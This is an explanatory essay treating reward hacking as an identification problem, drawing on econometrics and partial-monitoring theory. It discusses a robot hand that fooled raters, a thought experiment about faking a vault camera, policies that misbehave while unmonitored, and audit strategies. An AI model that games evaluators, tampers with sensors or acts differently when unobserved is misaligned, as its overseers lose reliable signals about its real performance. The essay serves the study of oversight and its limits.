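# Reward hacking as an identification problem: when an evaluator's observations determine the true outcome

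## What the evaluator sees and what the evaluator wants

In machine learning, reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high score during training without doing the task that the score should measure. In a well-known case from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems on human judgements instead of hand-written scoring rules. One task was to make a simulated robot hand grasp a ball. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked better, and training rewarded behaviour like the behaviour they had chosen. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hand ended up between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

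The clips could have misled even careful raters, because from the camera's angle a hand in front of a ball looks much like a hand around it, and the raters had no easy way to judge the distance between hand and ball. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a guide to depth.

The *evaluator* is the person, program or model whose judgement sets the reward, here the person rating the clips. The *state* is everything about the world, or about one training episode, that could matter to this person, including where the fingers and the ball are and where the camera points. The *outcome* is the feature of the state that the person cares about, here whether the fingers hold the ball. An *observation* is what the person receives about the state, here a clip. The *policy* is the rule the system in training uses to choose its actions.

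"Reward" can mean the *true reward*, which is the value of the actual outcome, or the *observed reward*, which is the value that the feedback assigns to it. A hand hovering in front of the ball has a high observed reward and a true reward of zero. Reward hacking means raising the observed reward while the true reward falls. The hand example doesn't quite fit this definition, since a policy that has never grasped anything has no true reward to lose. Its true reward is lower only than that of the policy the researchers hoped for. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) avoids this problem by counting behaviour that either bypasses or degrades the intended objective.

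### How ratings become behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but for a task like grasping, someone has to write a program that computes the reward, and such programs are easy to get wrong.

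Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind the robot hand, replaced the program with a loop of three processes that run side by side:

1. The policy acts and produces stretches of behaviour.
2. A person compares two clips of that behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and prefers one, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them.
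3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that would explain the person's choices. The policy then trains on the predicted rewards.

The link between rewards and choices is a formula. If the predicted rewards add up to $R_1$ over the first clip and $R_2$ over the second, the model takes the probability that the person prefers the first to be

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

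Equal totals give a probability of 50%. A lead of one unit gives about 73%, and a lead of two units about 88%. Fitting the predictor means choosing its rewards so that these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The predictor saves human time. OpenAI needed about 900 choices, less than an hour of one person's work, to teach a simulated robot a backflip, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. According to DeepMind (2017), a person has to review around 0.1% of the behaviour. For the rest, the policy receives the predictor's guess at what the person would have preferred.

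Errors can therefore enter in two places. The predictor can be wrong about the rater, for instance by giving high rewards to some odd movement that no person has yet judged. More ratings fix this, because as the policy drifts toward the odd movement, the rater sees clips of it and rejects them, and the predictor changes. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting ratings throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses of this kind. The rater can also be wrong about the ball, and the loop can't correct that error, because even a predictor that matched the rater perfectly would have rewarded the hovering hand.

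Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, write that the system "learned to fool the human evaluator". That describes the result fairly, but training could produce it without a policy that represents the rater or aims to mislead anyone. Early in training, the hand could move more or less at random and sometimes cross the line of sight. A clip of that would look more like a grasp than a clip of a hand waving in empty space, so the rater would prefer it and such movements would become more common.

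### A diamond, a camera and three states

It is hard to know how much an attentive rater could have worked out about depth from the original clips of the hand, so a thought experiment gives a clearer example. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A simplified version needs only three states. Suppose the evaluator receives one camera image each morning and nothing else, and gives a reward of 1 if the image shows the diamond and 0 if it doesn't.

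| State | Diamond | Camera | Image | True reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | present | clear | diamond | 1 | 1 |
| B | gone | clear | empty pedestal | 0 | 0 |
| C | gone | picture of the diamond pasted over the lens | diamond | 0 | 1 |

We assume the picture is perfect, so A and C produce identical images. States that produce the same observations are *observationally equivalent*. The evaluator cares about the diamond and would give C a zero if she knew. But her reward can depend only on the image, so A and C must receive the same reward whatever rule she uses.

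As long as the system can bring about only A or B, this is an excellent reward, because training on the image amounts to training on the diamond. The reward can fail once the system can also bring about C. Suppose one policy defends the vault and ends 90% of nights in A and the rest in B. Another lets the diamond go and pastes up the picture, which works on 99% of nights; on the remaining 1%, the image shows an empty pedestal. The observed rewards average 0.90 and 0.99, while the true rewards average 0.90 and 0. An algorithm that successfully maximizes observed reward will pick the second policy.

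She could grow suspicious and stop rewarding images of the diamond. Then neither A nor C would be rewarded, and the system would have no reason to guard the diamond.

Pasting a picture over a lens is *tampering*, which means acting on the sensors or the evaluator so that the observation no longer tracks the outcome. The robot hand only blocked its camera's view, without altering the camera. Although one act looks more alarming than the other, in both cases the evaluator can't tell a good state from a bad one because both produce the same picture.

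In real systems, it is important to distinguish images that are identical from images that are just easy to confuse. In robotics the evaluator is now often a model that scores video. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies from scratch on such scores and compared the progress the evaluator reported with the robot's actual progress. With general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro as evaluators, many policies reached high reported progress and almost no true success. Some of these failures were like the robot hand's. But when the researchers reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by main cause, 42% of those under GPT-5 were cases where the model reported a success that the video contradicted, for example by mistaking a hidden object for a lifted one. In only 11% was the object's state ambiguous in the available views.

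For the evaluator that Schroeder and colleagues built, also called SOLE-R1, the figures were 9% and 29%. These are shares of each model's own failures, so the second figure needn't mean that ambiguous views became more frequent. The pattern is still what one would expect, since training a better judge removes misreadings but leaves the cases where the view is ambiguous. SOLE-R1 tended to give low scores in those cases. Like the suspicious evaluator at the vault, it became harder to exploit, but it also withheld reward from near misses that the robot could have learned from.

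Misreading alone can cause serious problems. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that policies learned to open the wrong drawer in plain view of the camera. An evaluator can find that mistake by looking more closely at the video, but no amount of looking at the image will reveal C.

### Too little data, or the wrong kind

In 1949, the economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term *identification* for this difficulty. He split the problem of learning from data in two, in a discussion that Manski (2022) quotes at length in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*. An identification problem is whatever you still couldn't work out if you knew exactly how often every possible observation occurs, which no finite sample can tell you. Whatever you could work out with that knowledge, but can't yet because your sample is small and noisy, is a problem of estimation, or statistical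 inference. In practice, you can tell the two apart by asking whether unlimited data of the same kind would settle the question.

Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, describes a person and an image in a mirror that move at almost the same moment. The image could cause the person to move, the person could cause the image to move, or something else could move both. Watching more people in front of more mirrors won't show which is true, because all three hypotheses predict the same observations. We need to know something about optics and about people to tell.

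The vault example illustrates both problems. One is estimation error, which shrinks as the evaluator sees more mornings. Suppose the diamond appears in 95% of the morning images in the long run, and the nights are independent of one another. After 1,000 mornings, the evaluator's estimate of that percentage has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 0.7 percentage points. After 100,000 mornings, the standard error is about 0.07 percentage points.

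But the evaluator wanted to know how often the diamond was in the vault. The 95% is the share of nights that ended in A plus the share that ended in C, and the images don't show how to divide it between the two. The diamond could have been there on anywhere from 0 to 95% of nights. Observing 100,000 mornings instead of 1,000 gives a more precise estimate of the upper end of that range but doesn't narrow it.

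She has still learned something from the images, since they rule out anything above 95%. A quantity is *identified* when unlimited data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value, and *partially identified* when they rule out some values but leave more than one. Manski complains that social scientists long treated identification as yes-or-no and so overlooked how useful such bounds can be.

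Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, writes that larger samples sharpen the inferences we already make but don't let us make new kinds. New kinds of inference require either a different kind of data or further knowledge of what we are studying. The white lines in the robot-hand scene provided a different kind of data. The raters could still answer the same question, but the clips now differed in a way that depended on depth. In the terms used above, the researchers had changed the *observation model*, the rule (possibly random) that fixes which observations each state produces. A second camera in the vault, aimed at the first one's lens, would do the same for A and C.

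Further knowledge can also determine how often the diamond was there. If the evaluator assumes that nothing can reach the lens, C drops out and the answer is 95% of nights. But the images fit this assumption exactly as well as its opposite, so she can't be more confident in the answer than in the assumption. In general, stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

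An economist who can't identify a quantity can report a range and stop there. A training process doesn't have that option, because it has to end with some policy, and the policy itself affects how often C comes about. This doesn't mean that training must end in C. Pasting up the picture may be difficult, or the system may never happen to try it, and then the diamond stays safe for reasons unrelated to the ratings.

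How much reward hacking occurs because the observations do not determine the true outcome, and how much because evaluators misjudge what they observe? When the observations do not determine the outcome, what further data or assumptions would let training favour A over C?

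## When an observation determines an outcome

The vault camera's image determines the outcome on some mornings but not on others. An image of the diamond could come from state A or state C, but an image of an empty pedestal can only come from state B, so the evaluator knows that the diamond is gone. A definition of identification should therefore apply to single observations as well as to the camera as a whole.

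Let $S$ be the set of states we consider possible. Each state $s$ produces an observation $O(s)$ and has an outcome $g(s)$, which is 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it isn't. An observation $o$ identifies the outcome if $g$ has the same value in every state that produces $o$. The outcome is identified everywhere if every observation that can occur identifies it. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) uses two functions of this kind to cover definitions of identification that had developed separately in econometrics, statistics and biology.

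This is the same as requiring that one can compute the outcome from the observation, so that some function $f$ satisfies $g(s)=f(O(s))$ in every state. The proof takes two lines:

- If such an $f$ exists and $O(s)=O(s')$, then $g(s)=f(O(s))=f(O(s'))=g(s')$.
- If $g$ has a single value on each set of states that share an observation $o$, define $f(o)$ as that value, and $g(s)=f(O(s))$ follows.

We can read $f$ as a reward rule. A rule that always rewards the true outcome exists exactly when the observations identify that outcome. In the vault, no such rule exists, because $f$ would have to give an image of the diamond both a 1 for A and a 0 for C.

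Since $f$ can be any function, the condition already allows for the best possible reading of the images. Processing them first doesn't help, because two states with the same image also have the same sharpened or cropped image. *STAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on reward hacking that exploits how a system presents its answers, proves a version of this for numerical rewards. It compares two hypothetical worlds with the same distribution of scores, one where every score is clean and one where an attack has inflated every score by the same amount. No one can distinguish the two worlds by clipping the scores, taking medians or rescaling them.

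An observation can identify the outcome without identifying every detail of the state, such as whether it rained on the roof of the vault. *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans, 1949) describes a market in which an economist sees only the prices and quantities where the supply and demand lines cross. Koopmans imagined a prankster who blends the two true equations in different proportions and presents the blends as supply and demand. The blends fit every observation as well as the true equations do, so no amount of data can reveal the substitution. But if rainfall shifts the supply of a crop without affecting demand, the crossing points move along the demand line as rainfall varies. These points reveal the slope of the demand line, while the slope of the supply line remains unknown.

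### A scale and a rock

If we add a scale under the diamond, each morning's observation consists of an image and a weight. The table includes a fourth state, D, in which someone has also put a rock on the scale.

| State | What happened | Image | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | diamond in place | diamond | full | 1 |
| B | diamond gone | empty pedestal | zero | 0 |
| C | diamond gone, picture over the lens | diamond | zero | 0 |
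| D | diamond gone, picture over the lens, rock on the scale | diamond | full | 0 |

When only A, B and C are possible, the two readings identify the outcome. The evaluator gives a 1 for a full weight and a 0 for an empty scale, and she is always right. Once D is possible, she can't always be right, because D and A produce the same image and weight. The scale works as well as before, and only the set of states that the system can bring about has changed.

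Identification thus depends on both the sensors and the list of possible states. An extra sensor can separate states that looked alike without merging any that looked different, while an extra state can only make identification harder. The scale was still worth adding, because a system that could once fool the sensors with a picture now needs a rock as well. The remedy in *STAR-GRPO* has the same strength and limit. It scores each answer a second time in a standard form and compares the two scores, which exposes an attack that works on only one of them. An attack that raises both scores by the same amount doesn't change the difference, so the comparison misses it.

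The evaluator can also shorten the list by making assumptions. Basse and Bojinov define an assumption as a restriction on the set of possible states, and ask whether any observation could refute it. Assuming that nobody puts a rock on the scale removes D and makes the outcome identified, but no reading could refute this assumption, because A already produces every reading that D does. Assuming that the diamond never leaves the vault removes B, C and D, and observing an empty pedestal even once would refute it.

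In *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) argued that scientific honesty forbids adopting an assumption just because it makes the answer identifiable. They thought a model should rest on prior knowledge of the subject, and possibly on simplicity.

### Observations that are partly random

Most real checks are less regular than the camera. A set of software tests catches some bugs and misses others, and a tired rater approves work she would have rejected when rested. To describe such checks, let $K$ be a table with one row for each state and one column for each observation. The entry $P(o\mid s)$ is the probability of observing $o$ in state $s$, so each row adds up to 1.

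Over many episodes, the states occur in some proportions $p(s)$, which we can call the mix. The evaluator doesn't see the mix. She sees how often each observation occurs,

$$q(o)=\sum_s p(s)\,P(o\mid s),$$

and she wants to know the average outcome, $\sum_s p(s)\,g(s)$. As Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, points out, definitions of identification are somewhat circular, because they have to start by taking something else as known. Here we take $q$ as known, which amounts to assuming that she has watched one fixed policy for a very long time. In training the policy keeps changing, so this is generous to her.

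She can work out the average outcome for every possible mix exactly when there are scores $f(o)$ with

$$g(s)=\sum_o P(o\mid s)\,f(o)\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

In other words, the evaluator must be able to give each observation a score so that the expected score in every state equals the outcome in that state. Equivalently, $g$ must lie in the *column space* of $K$, the set of all sums of multiples of its columns.

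If such scores exist, the average score equals the average outcome whatever the mix:

$$\sum_o q(o)f(o)=\sum_s p(s)\sum_o P(o\mid s)f(o)=\sum_s p(s)g(s).$$

If $g$ is not a linear combination of the columns of $K$, there is a vector $d$, with one entry for each state, that is perpendicular to every column of $K$ but not to $g$. The columns of $K$ add up to a column of ones, so the entries of $d$ add up to zero. Adding a small multiple of $d$ to a mix in which every state has positive weight therefore gives another valid mix with the same observation frequencies but a different average outcome, so the frequencies can't determine the average.

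With the original camera, each row of $K$ contains a single 1, and the condition becomes $g(s)=f(O(s))$, as before. For the states A, B and C, the vector $d$ moves weight from A to C, so the images stay the same but the diamond is there less often.

### Half the cases are good, but which half?

Suppose an inspection passes 90% of good cases and 20% of bad ones. If a share $\pi$ of the cases is good, the pass rate is

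$$0.9\pi+0.2(1-\pi)=0.2+0.7\pi.$$

A pass rate of 0.55 therefore implies that $\pi=0.5$. The column-space condition requires scores of $8/7$ for a pass and $-2/7$ for a fail. The expected score is $0.9\times 8/7-0.1\times 2/7=1$ for a good case and $0.2\times 8/7-0.8\times 2/7=0$ for a bad case. Both scores lie outside the range from 0 to 1 that a single case can be worth, but they are correct on average.

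The inspection identifies the share of good cases in the population, but not which cases are good. Of 100 cases, 50 are good and 50 are bad, and 45 of the good cases and 10 of the bad ones pass. A case that passed is good with probability $45/55$, or about 82%, and a case that failed is good with probability of about 11%. An inspection could determine whether each case is good only if no result occurred for both good and bad cases. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training with an automatic checker, proves for its own setting that no monitor can guarantee the true label of an accepted answer, even when some accepted answers are known to be wrong.

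All of this depends on the 90% and the 20%, and training can change both. The 20% is an average over the bad cases that someone happened to measure, and bad cases vary widely. A blank report will hardly ever pass, while a fluent report with invented figures may pass often. Training rewards whatever passes, so it tends to replace blank reports with fluent ones.

Suppose that after some training only 30% of cases are good, and the bad ones now pass 60% of the time. The pass rate is $0.9\times0.3+0.6\times0.7=0.69$. An evaluator who still uses the old pass rates computes $(0.69-0.2)/0.7=0.70$. She concludes that the share of good cases has risen from 50% to 70%, when it has fallen to 30%.

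$K$ has three rows, one for good cases, one for bad cases that pass 20% of the time, and one for bad cases that pass 60% of the time. The scores for a pass and a fail average to zero for both kinds of bad case only if both scores are zero. Good cases then score zero too, so $g$ is outside the column space of $K$.

Koopmans saw the same difficulty in economic forecasting. While the process behind the data stays the same, past frequencies are enough for prediction, even if nobody knows what produced them. They are no longer enough when a government changes the process, for example by changing income tax rates, which it may do partly because of the forecast. In training, the process changes all the time, because the algorithm uses the inspection results to change the policy that produces the cases.

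If the evaluator doesn't know the error rates, she can't infer the share of good cases from one inspection, because a pass rate of 0.55 is compatible with any share. *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) studies models in which several observations depend on a hidden class and are otherwise independent. With three such inspections, the evaluator could almost always infer both the error rates and the share of good cases, provided she knew which class to call "good". A policy that learns to fool all three inspections at once would violate the independence assumption.

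### Ranges instead of answers

If 90% of the images show the diamond, the share of nights with the diamond present can be anything from 0 to 0.9. For any $x$ in this range, a mix with $x$ of the nights in A, $0.9-x$ in C and 0.1 in B produces these images.

The range is the *identification region*, the set of all values that fit the observations and the assumptions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) distinguishes it from an *outer region*, which also contains the true value but may include others that the data could have ruled out. For the diamond, "between 0 and 1" is an outer region because it contains the true value but doesn't use the images to narrow the range.

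Suppose the evaluator has good reason to believe that at most 5% of episodes are faked. Then at most 0.05 of the nights are in C, and the diamond was there on 0.85 to 0.9 of all nights. If the limit is instead that at most 5% of the *diamond images* are fake, the lower end rises slightly to $0.95\times0.9=0.855$.

A faked image of the vault can only hide a loss. Other faults could also make a diamond that is still there look missing. If up to 5% of records may be wrong in either direction, the range becomes 0.85 to 0.95. If errors were independent of the true outcome, it would narrow to about 0.895 to 0.947. Horowitz and Manski, whose work Molinari reviews, call the first case corrupted data and the second contaminated data. An evaluator who worries about tampering should use the wider range, because a system that fakes images has most reason to do so when the diamond is gone.

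Missing records also lead to bounds, which Manski (2026) derives in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* by splitting the population into an observed part and a missing part. If a camera that no one can fake records only 80% of nights and shows the diamond on 95% of those, then the diamond was present and on record for $0.8\times0.95=0.76$ of all nights. It may have been there on all of the unrecorded nights or on none of them, so the true share lies between 0.76 and 0.96.

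Many researchers would instead assume that the missing nights resemble the recorded ones and report 0.95. Manski finds this assumption rarely credible outside ideal randomized experiments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise criticizes the common machine learning practice of filling the gaps with artificial values drawn from the observed data. In the vault, the assumption would fail if whatever removes the diamond also tends to switch off the camera.

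Bounds also offer a compromise for the inspection with changing error rates. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) describes a proposal by Manski and Pepper to replace the assumption that a quantity stays the same with the assumption that it changes by no more than a stated amount. Suppose the pass rate $b$ for bad cases is within 10 percentage points of the measured 20%, while good cases still pass 90% of the time. With an overall pass rate of 0.55, the share of good cases is

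$$\pi=\frac{0.55-b}{0.9-b},$$

which runs from about 42% when $b=0.3$ to about 56% when $b=0.1$. That could be quite useful, especially if the evaluator only has to choose between two policies and doesn't need the exact share. But the 10 points need a justification of their own. If she allowed for a change of 40 points, as in the training example, the range would run from 0 to 61%.

### Noise, small samples and wrong models

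Noise by itself doesn't prevent identification. The noisy inspection still identifies the share of good cases if its error rates are known and stable. The vault camera doesn't identify how often the diamond is there, even though it has no noise.

Noise raises the number of cases that the evaluator needs. After 100 inspections, a pass rate of 0.55 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. She divides by 0.7 to get the share of good cases, which makes the standard error about 7 points. After 10,000 inspections, it falls to about 0.7 points. If the inspection passed 55% of good cases and 45% of bad ones, she would have to divide by 0.1, and 10,000 inspections would still leave a standard error of about 5 points. Econometricians call this *weak identification*, meaning that the share can be determined in principle, but only with an enormous sample.

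A wrong model of the sensor is a separate problem, and a larger sample can make it harder to notice. The evaluator who arrived at 70% had a formula with exactly one solution, and more inspections would only have made her surer of it. Koopmans stressed that such conclusions depend on the model being valid. Sometimes the data can expose a bad model. If good cases pass 90% of the time and bad cases 20%, no mix of the two can have a pass rate of 95%, so a long-run rate that high would prove that the error rates are wrong. A pass rate of 69% is possible under those error rates, so it would not reveal whether they are wrong.

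We can call her mistake a wrong model or a failure of identification, depending on what she was willing to consider possible. If she insists that bad cases still pass 20% of the time, she gets a precise answer from a false assumption. If she admits that training may have produced bad cases that pass more often, she no longer has a precise answer. Even if she can still trust the 90% pass rate for good cases, she can conclude from an overall pass rate of 69% only that at most 77% of the cases are good.

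## Knowing enough to choose well

An evaluator who can't identify a quantity may still know what to do about it. Suppose whenever the vault camera shows the diamond, she must either certify that it is there or raise the alarm, and either mistake counts as a loss of 1. If she knows that at most 5% of these images are fake, then certifying is wrong at most 5% of the time, while raising the alarm is wrong at least 95% of the time. She doesn't know the exact share of fakes, but certifying is the better choice for every share she considers possible.

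She can even choose well without knowing the total loss from each choice. Suppose she is comparing two locks for the vault door. On any night, a thief may be able to defeat one lock, both or neither, and a theft is a loss of 1. Rain may also leak through the roof, which adds a loss of 1 whichever lock she uses. If a camera whose footage no one can fake shows thefts but not leaks, she never learns her total loss for a night. But leaks add the same loss under either lock, so she can find the better one by counting thefts.

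### A loss matrix and a feedback matrix

The theory of *partial monitoring* studies repeated choices of this kind. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) describes them as a game over $n$ rounds. Before the first round, an opponent secretly fixes the outcome of every round. In each round, the evaluator picks an action. A *loss matrix* $L$ gives the loss for each combination of action and outcome, and a *feedback matrix* $\Phi$ gives what she observes. She knows both matrices from the start but sees neither the outcome nor her loss.

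In the game below, a system submits results that may be genuine or fake. The evaluator can accept a result, reject it or *audit* it. An audit reveals the true outcome of one case at a cost $c$. The evaluator then handles the result correctly, so $c$ is the total cost of the audit.

| Action | Loss if genuine | Loss if fake | Feedback if genuine | Feedback if fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 1 | none | none |
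| Reject | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| Inspect | $c$ | $c$ | "genuine" | "fake" |

Lattimore and Szepesvári use the same game as a simple model of a spam filter that can answer "don't know".

Her *regret* is her total loss minus the total loss of the single action that would have been best for the whole sequence. The *minimax regret* is the expected regret of the best possible strategy on the sequence that is worst for it. If the minimax regret grows more slowly than $n$, her average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

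To keep regret low, she has to learn how the losses of different actions compare. A pair of actions $a$ and $b$ is *globally observable* if there is a function $v$ of the action and the feedback such that

$$\sum_k v\big(k,\Phi(k,i)\big)=L(a,i)-L(b,i)\quad\text{for every outcome } i,$$

where the sum runs over all actions $k$. This resembles the column-space condition for identifying an average outcome, except that a difference in losses takes the place of the outcome and the evaluator can pool feedback from different actions. For the locks, $v$ is 1 for a theft through lock $a$, −1 for a theft through lock $b$, and 0 otherwise.

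The loss from accepting a result minus the loss from rejecting it is −1 if the result is genuine and 1 if it is fake, so inspecting a result shows the evaluator this difference. If she inspects only a random 1% of results, she can still get an unbiased estimate of the average difference. She records −100 for each genuine result she finds, 100 for each fake, and 0 for each result she doesn't inspect, then averages these numbers.

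*Local observability* also restricts which actions the feedback may come from. Each action is best for some range of mixes of outcomes, and two actions are *neighbours* if their ranges share a border. In general, the border must have one dimension fewer than the ranges. Here the mixes lie on a line from 0% to 100% fakes, so a border is a point. Two neighbours are locally observable if $v$ can be zero for every action except those two and any others that tie with them everywhere on the border. A game is globally observable if every pair of neighbours is globally observable, and locally observable if every pair is locally observable.

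### Four rates of regret

These conditions sort all games with finitely many actions and outcomes into four classes.

| Class | Condition | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | no neighbouring actions | 0 |
| Easy | neighbours exist, and all are locally observable | of order $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors |
| Hard | globally but not locally observable | of order $n^{2/3}$ |
| Hopeless | not globally observable | of order $n$ |

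In a trivial game, one action is at least as good as every other whatever happens, so there is nothing to learn. In an easy game, the evaluator learns what she needs from actions that are themselves close to best. In a hard game, she can learn it only by sometimes taking an action she knows is worse. In a hopeless game, no strategy guarantees that her average regret will shrink. Ignoring constants, the lowest total regret she can guarantee over $n$ rounds is $\sqrt n$ in an easy game and $n^{2/3}$ in a hard one, which over a million rounds is 1,000 and 10,000.

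Bartók and colleagues established most of this classification in 2014. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed it by covering games with actions that are never the only best choice but can still provide useful information.

### Accept, reject or inspect

Without the option to inspect, no strategy can guarantee the evaluator an expected regret below $n/2$ over $n$ results. She gets no feedback, so on average she accepts the same number of results, $m$, whether all of them are genuine or all of them are fake. She loses $m$ if they are all fake and $n-m$ if they are all genuine. The best single action loses nothing in either case, so her two regrets add up to $n$, and at least one of them is $n/2$ or more. She can guarantee an expected regret of at most $n/2$ by flipping a coin to decide whether to accept each result.

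Now suppose her loss from inspecting is above 1/2. Inspecting is then never the best action on average, because accepting has a lower loss when fewer than half of the results are fake, and rejecting has a lower loss when more than half are. Accepting and rejecting are therefore neighbours, with a border at 50% fakes, where inspecting has a higher loss than either. Accepting and rejecting give no feedback, so any $v$ that uses only these two actions has the same sum for genuine and fake results, and that sum can't equal both −1 and 1. The game is globally but not locally observable, which makes it hard.

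The proof that regret must reach order $n^{2/3}$ compares two cases that differ only slightly. In one, each result is fake with probability $(1-\Delta)/2$, and accepting is better by $\Delta$ per result. In the other, the probability is $(1+\Delta)/2$, and rejecting is better by $\Delta$. Only inspections can tell the two apart. If the evaluator makes $T$ inspections on average in the first case, the argument of Lattimore and Szepesvári shows that for small $\Delta$ her regrets in the two cases add up to at least

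$$\frac{c-\tfrac12}{2}\,T+\frac{n\Delta}{8}\,e^{-C\Delta^2T},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The left-hand term is what the inspections cost. The right-hand term is the cost of choosing wrongly, which falls as she inspects more. Now make $\Delta$ proportional to $n^{-1/3}$. If $T$ is above $n^{2/3}$, the inspections alone cost an amount of order $n^{2/3}$. If $T$ is below that, $\Delta^2T$ stays bounded, and the cost of choosing wrongly is of order $n\Delta$, which is again $n^{2/3}$.

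She can also achieve this rate. Suppose $c=0.6$, a million results come in, and a stable 50.5% of them are fake. If she inspects the first 10,000, she loses about 1,000 more than if she rejected them. Her estimate of the share of fakes then has a standard error of half a percentage point, so it could still fall below 50%. If it does and she accepts the rest, she loses 0.01 more per result than if she rejected them, or about 10,000 in total. If the share isn't stable, she has to spread her inspections randomly across the results, since otherwise all the fakes could arrive after her last inspection.

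When $c$ is below 1/2, inspecting is sometimes the best action. At $c=0.2$, accepting is best if fewer than 20% of results are fake, rejecting is best if more than 80% are, and inspecting is best in between. The ranges where accepting and rejecting are best no longer touch, so each has only inspecting as a neighbour. Inspection feedback alone reveals the difference in loss between inspecting and each of the other two actions, so the game is locally observable and regret falls to order $\sqrt n$. The evaluator is unsure whether to accept or inspect only when the share of fakes is near 20%, where the two actions have about the same expected loss, so inspecting to learn more adds little regret.

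At exactly $c=1/2$, inspecting ties with accepting and rejecting at the border between them, so the game is still easy. At $c=0$ it is trivial, because she can inspect everything without loss. The jump in difficulty just above 1/2 has little effect at first. With $c=0.51$, an inspection near the border adds only 0.01 more loss than accepting or rejecting, and a rough calculation suggests that the slower rate begins to matter only after about 10,000 rounds.

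An evaluator can also have low regret while accepting many fake results. If $c=0.6$ and half of the results are fake, an evaluator who accepts every result has no regret, because no single action would have given a lower loss.

### The same feedback with different goals

A game's class depends on what the evaluator cares about as well as on what she sees. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (Zhang and Tewari, 2023) studies a program that repeatedly ranks a fixed list of items and learns the relevance of only the top $k$ items. With at least three items and $k=1$, regret is of order $\sqrt n$ if the goal is to place as many relevant items as possible among the first few. Regret is of order $n^{2/3}$ if the loss is the number of pairs in which an irrelevant item ranks above a relevant one. Chaudhuri and Tewari showed earlier that regret becomes linear if that number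 is divided by the number of pairs that could have been in the wrong order.

More feedback can move a game into a better class, but it may take a lot. When rankings are scored by a plain count of misordered pairs, the game stays hard until the feedback reveals the relevance of all items but one, for example, nine items in a list of ten.

### When the reward is sometimes hidden

In these games, an action affects only the current round. Reinforcement learning usually works with a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action, so an action also affects what is possible later. The learner is now the system in training. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) adds a *monitor*, which determines whether the system sees its reward. In the paper's example, a household robot spills water while its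 owner is out. The true reward is negative, because the owner would have given a negative reward, but the robot receives no number.

How training treats unseen rewards matters a great deal. In one example, a system moves between three places, A, B and C, and can ask to see its reward without penalty. A round trip between B and C earns 0 in total. A round trip between A and B earns −10 on one leg and 2 on the other. If training counts an unseen reward as zero, the system scores highest in training by travelling between A and B and asking only on the leg that earns 2. It then appears to earn 2 per round trip but actually loses 8.

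Parisi and colleagues saw the same behaviour in small grid worlds where asking carried a penalty of 0.2 and some squares carried a penalty of 10. Systems that counted missing rewards as zero crossed the penalty squares while unmonitored. Systems that skipped every step with a missing reward during training learned to act well only while monitored. The method that worked in all the grids kept a running average of the rewards seen for each state and action, and used that average whenever the reward was missing, so the penalty of 10 still counted when the system was unmonitored.

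This method works only if the monitor shows each reward at least some of the time. To describe what is possible otherwise, Parisi and colleagues call two monitored processes *indistinguishable* if every policy produces the same observations in both, with the same probabilities. If the monitor never shows false rewards, such processes can differ only in rewards that it never shows. A problem is *solvable* if a single policy is optimal for every process indistinguishable from the real one, and *unsolvable* otherwise. An unsolvable problem is *hopeless* if the observations rule out no reward function.

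*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example of a solvable problem that is still difficult to learn. A corridor has a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end, and the system sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button. But the system has to press it during training to learn this, much as the evaluator in a hard game has to accept a loss to inspect. Many learning algorithms explore by assuming that whatever they haven't tested is excellent. In the corridor, such an algorithm keeps collecting the near coin, because it never sees a reward that would correct the assumption.

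*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an unsolvable problem with three doors. One leads to gold bars, another to a snake, and the third to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The system never sees which of the two is behind the third door, and no policy is best in both cases. The problem isn't hopeless, because the system can still learn to take the gold instead of the visible snake. It would be hopeless if the monitor hid the result behind every door.

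If the last door could hide only a snake or a single coin, taking the gold would be best either way. The problem would then be solvable even though one reward stays hidden forever.

In partial monitoring, "hopeless" is a broader term that includes the three doors, because the regret from passing up a possible treasure grows linearly. Some strategies for a hopeless game are still better than others. Without inspections, flipping a coin limits the evaluator's regret to $n/2$, while always accepting can raise it to $n$. Lattimore and Szepesvári list finding a finer measure for hopeless games as an open problem.

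### Newer results and the assumptions behind them

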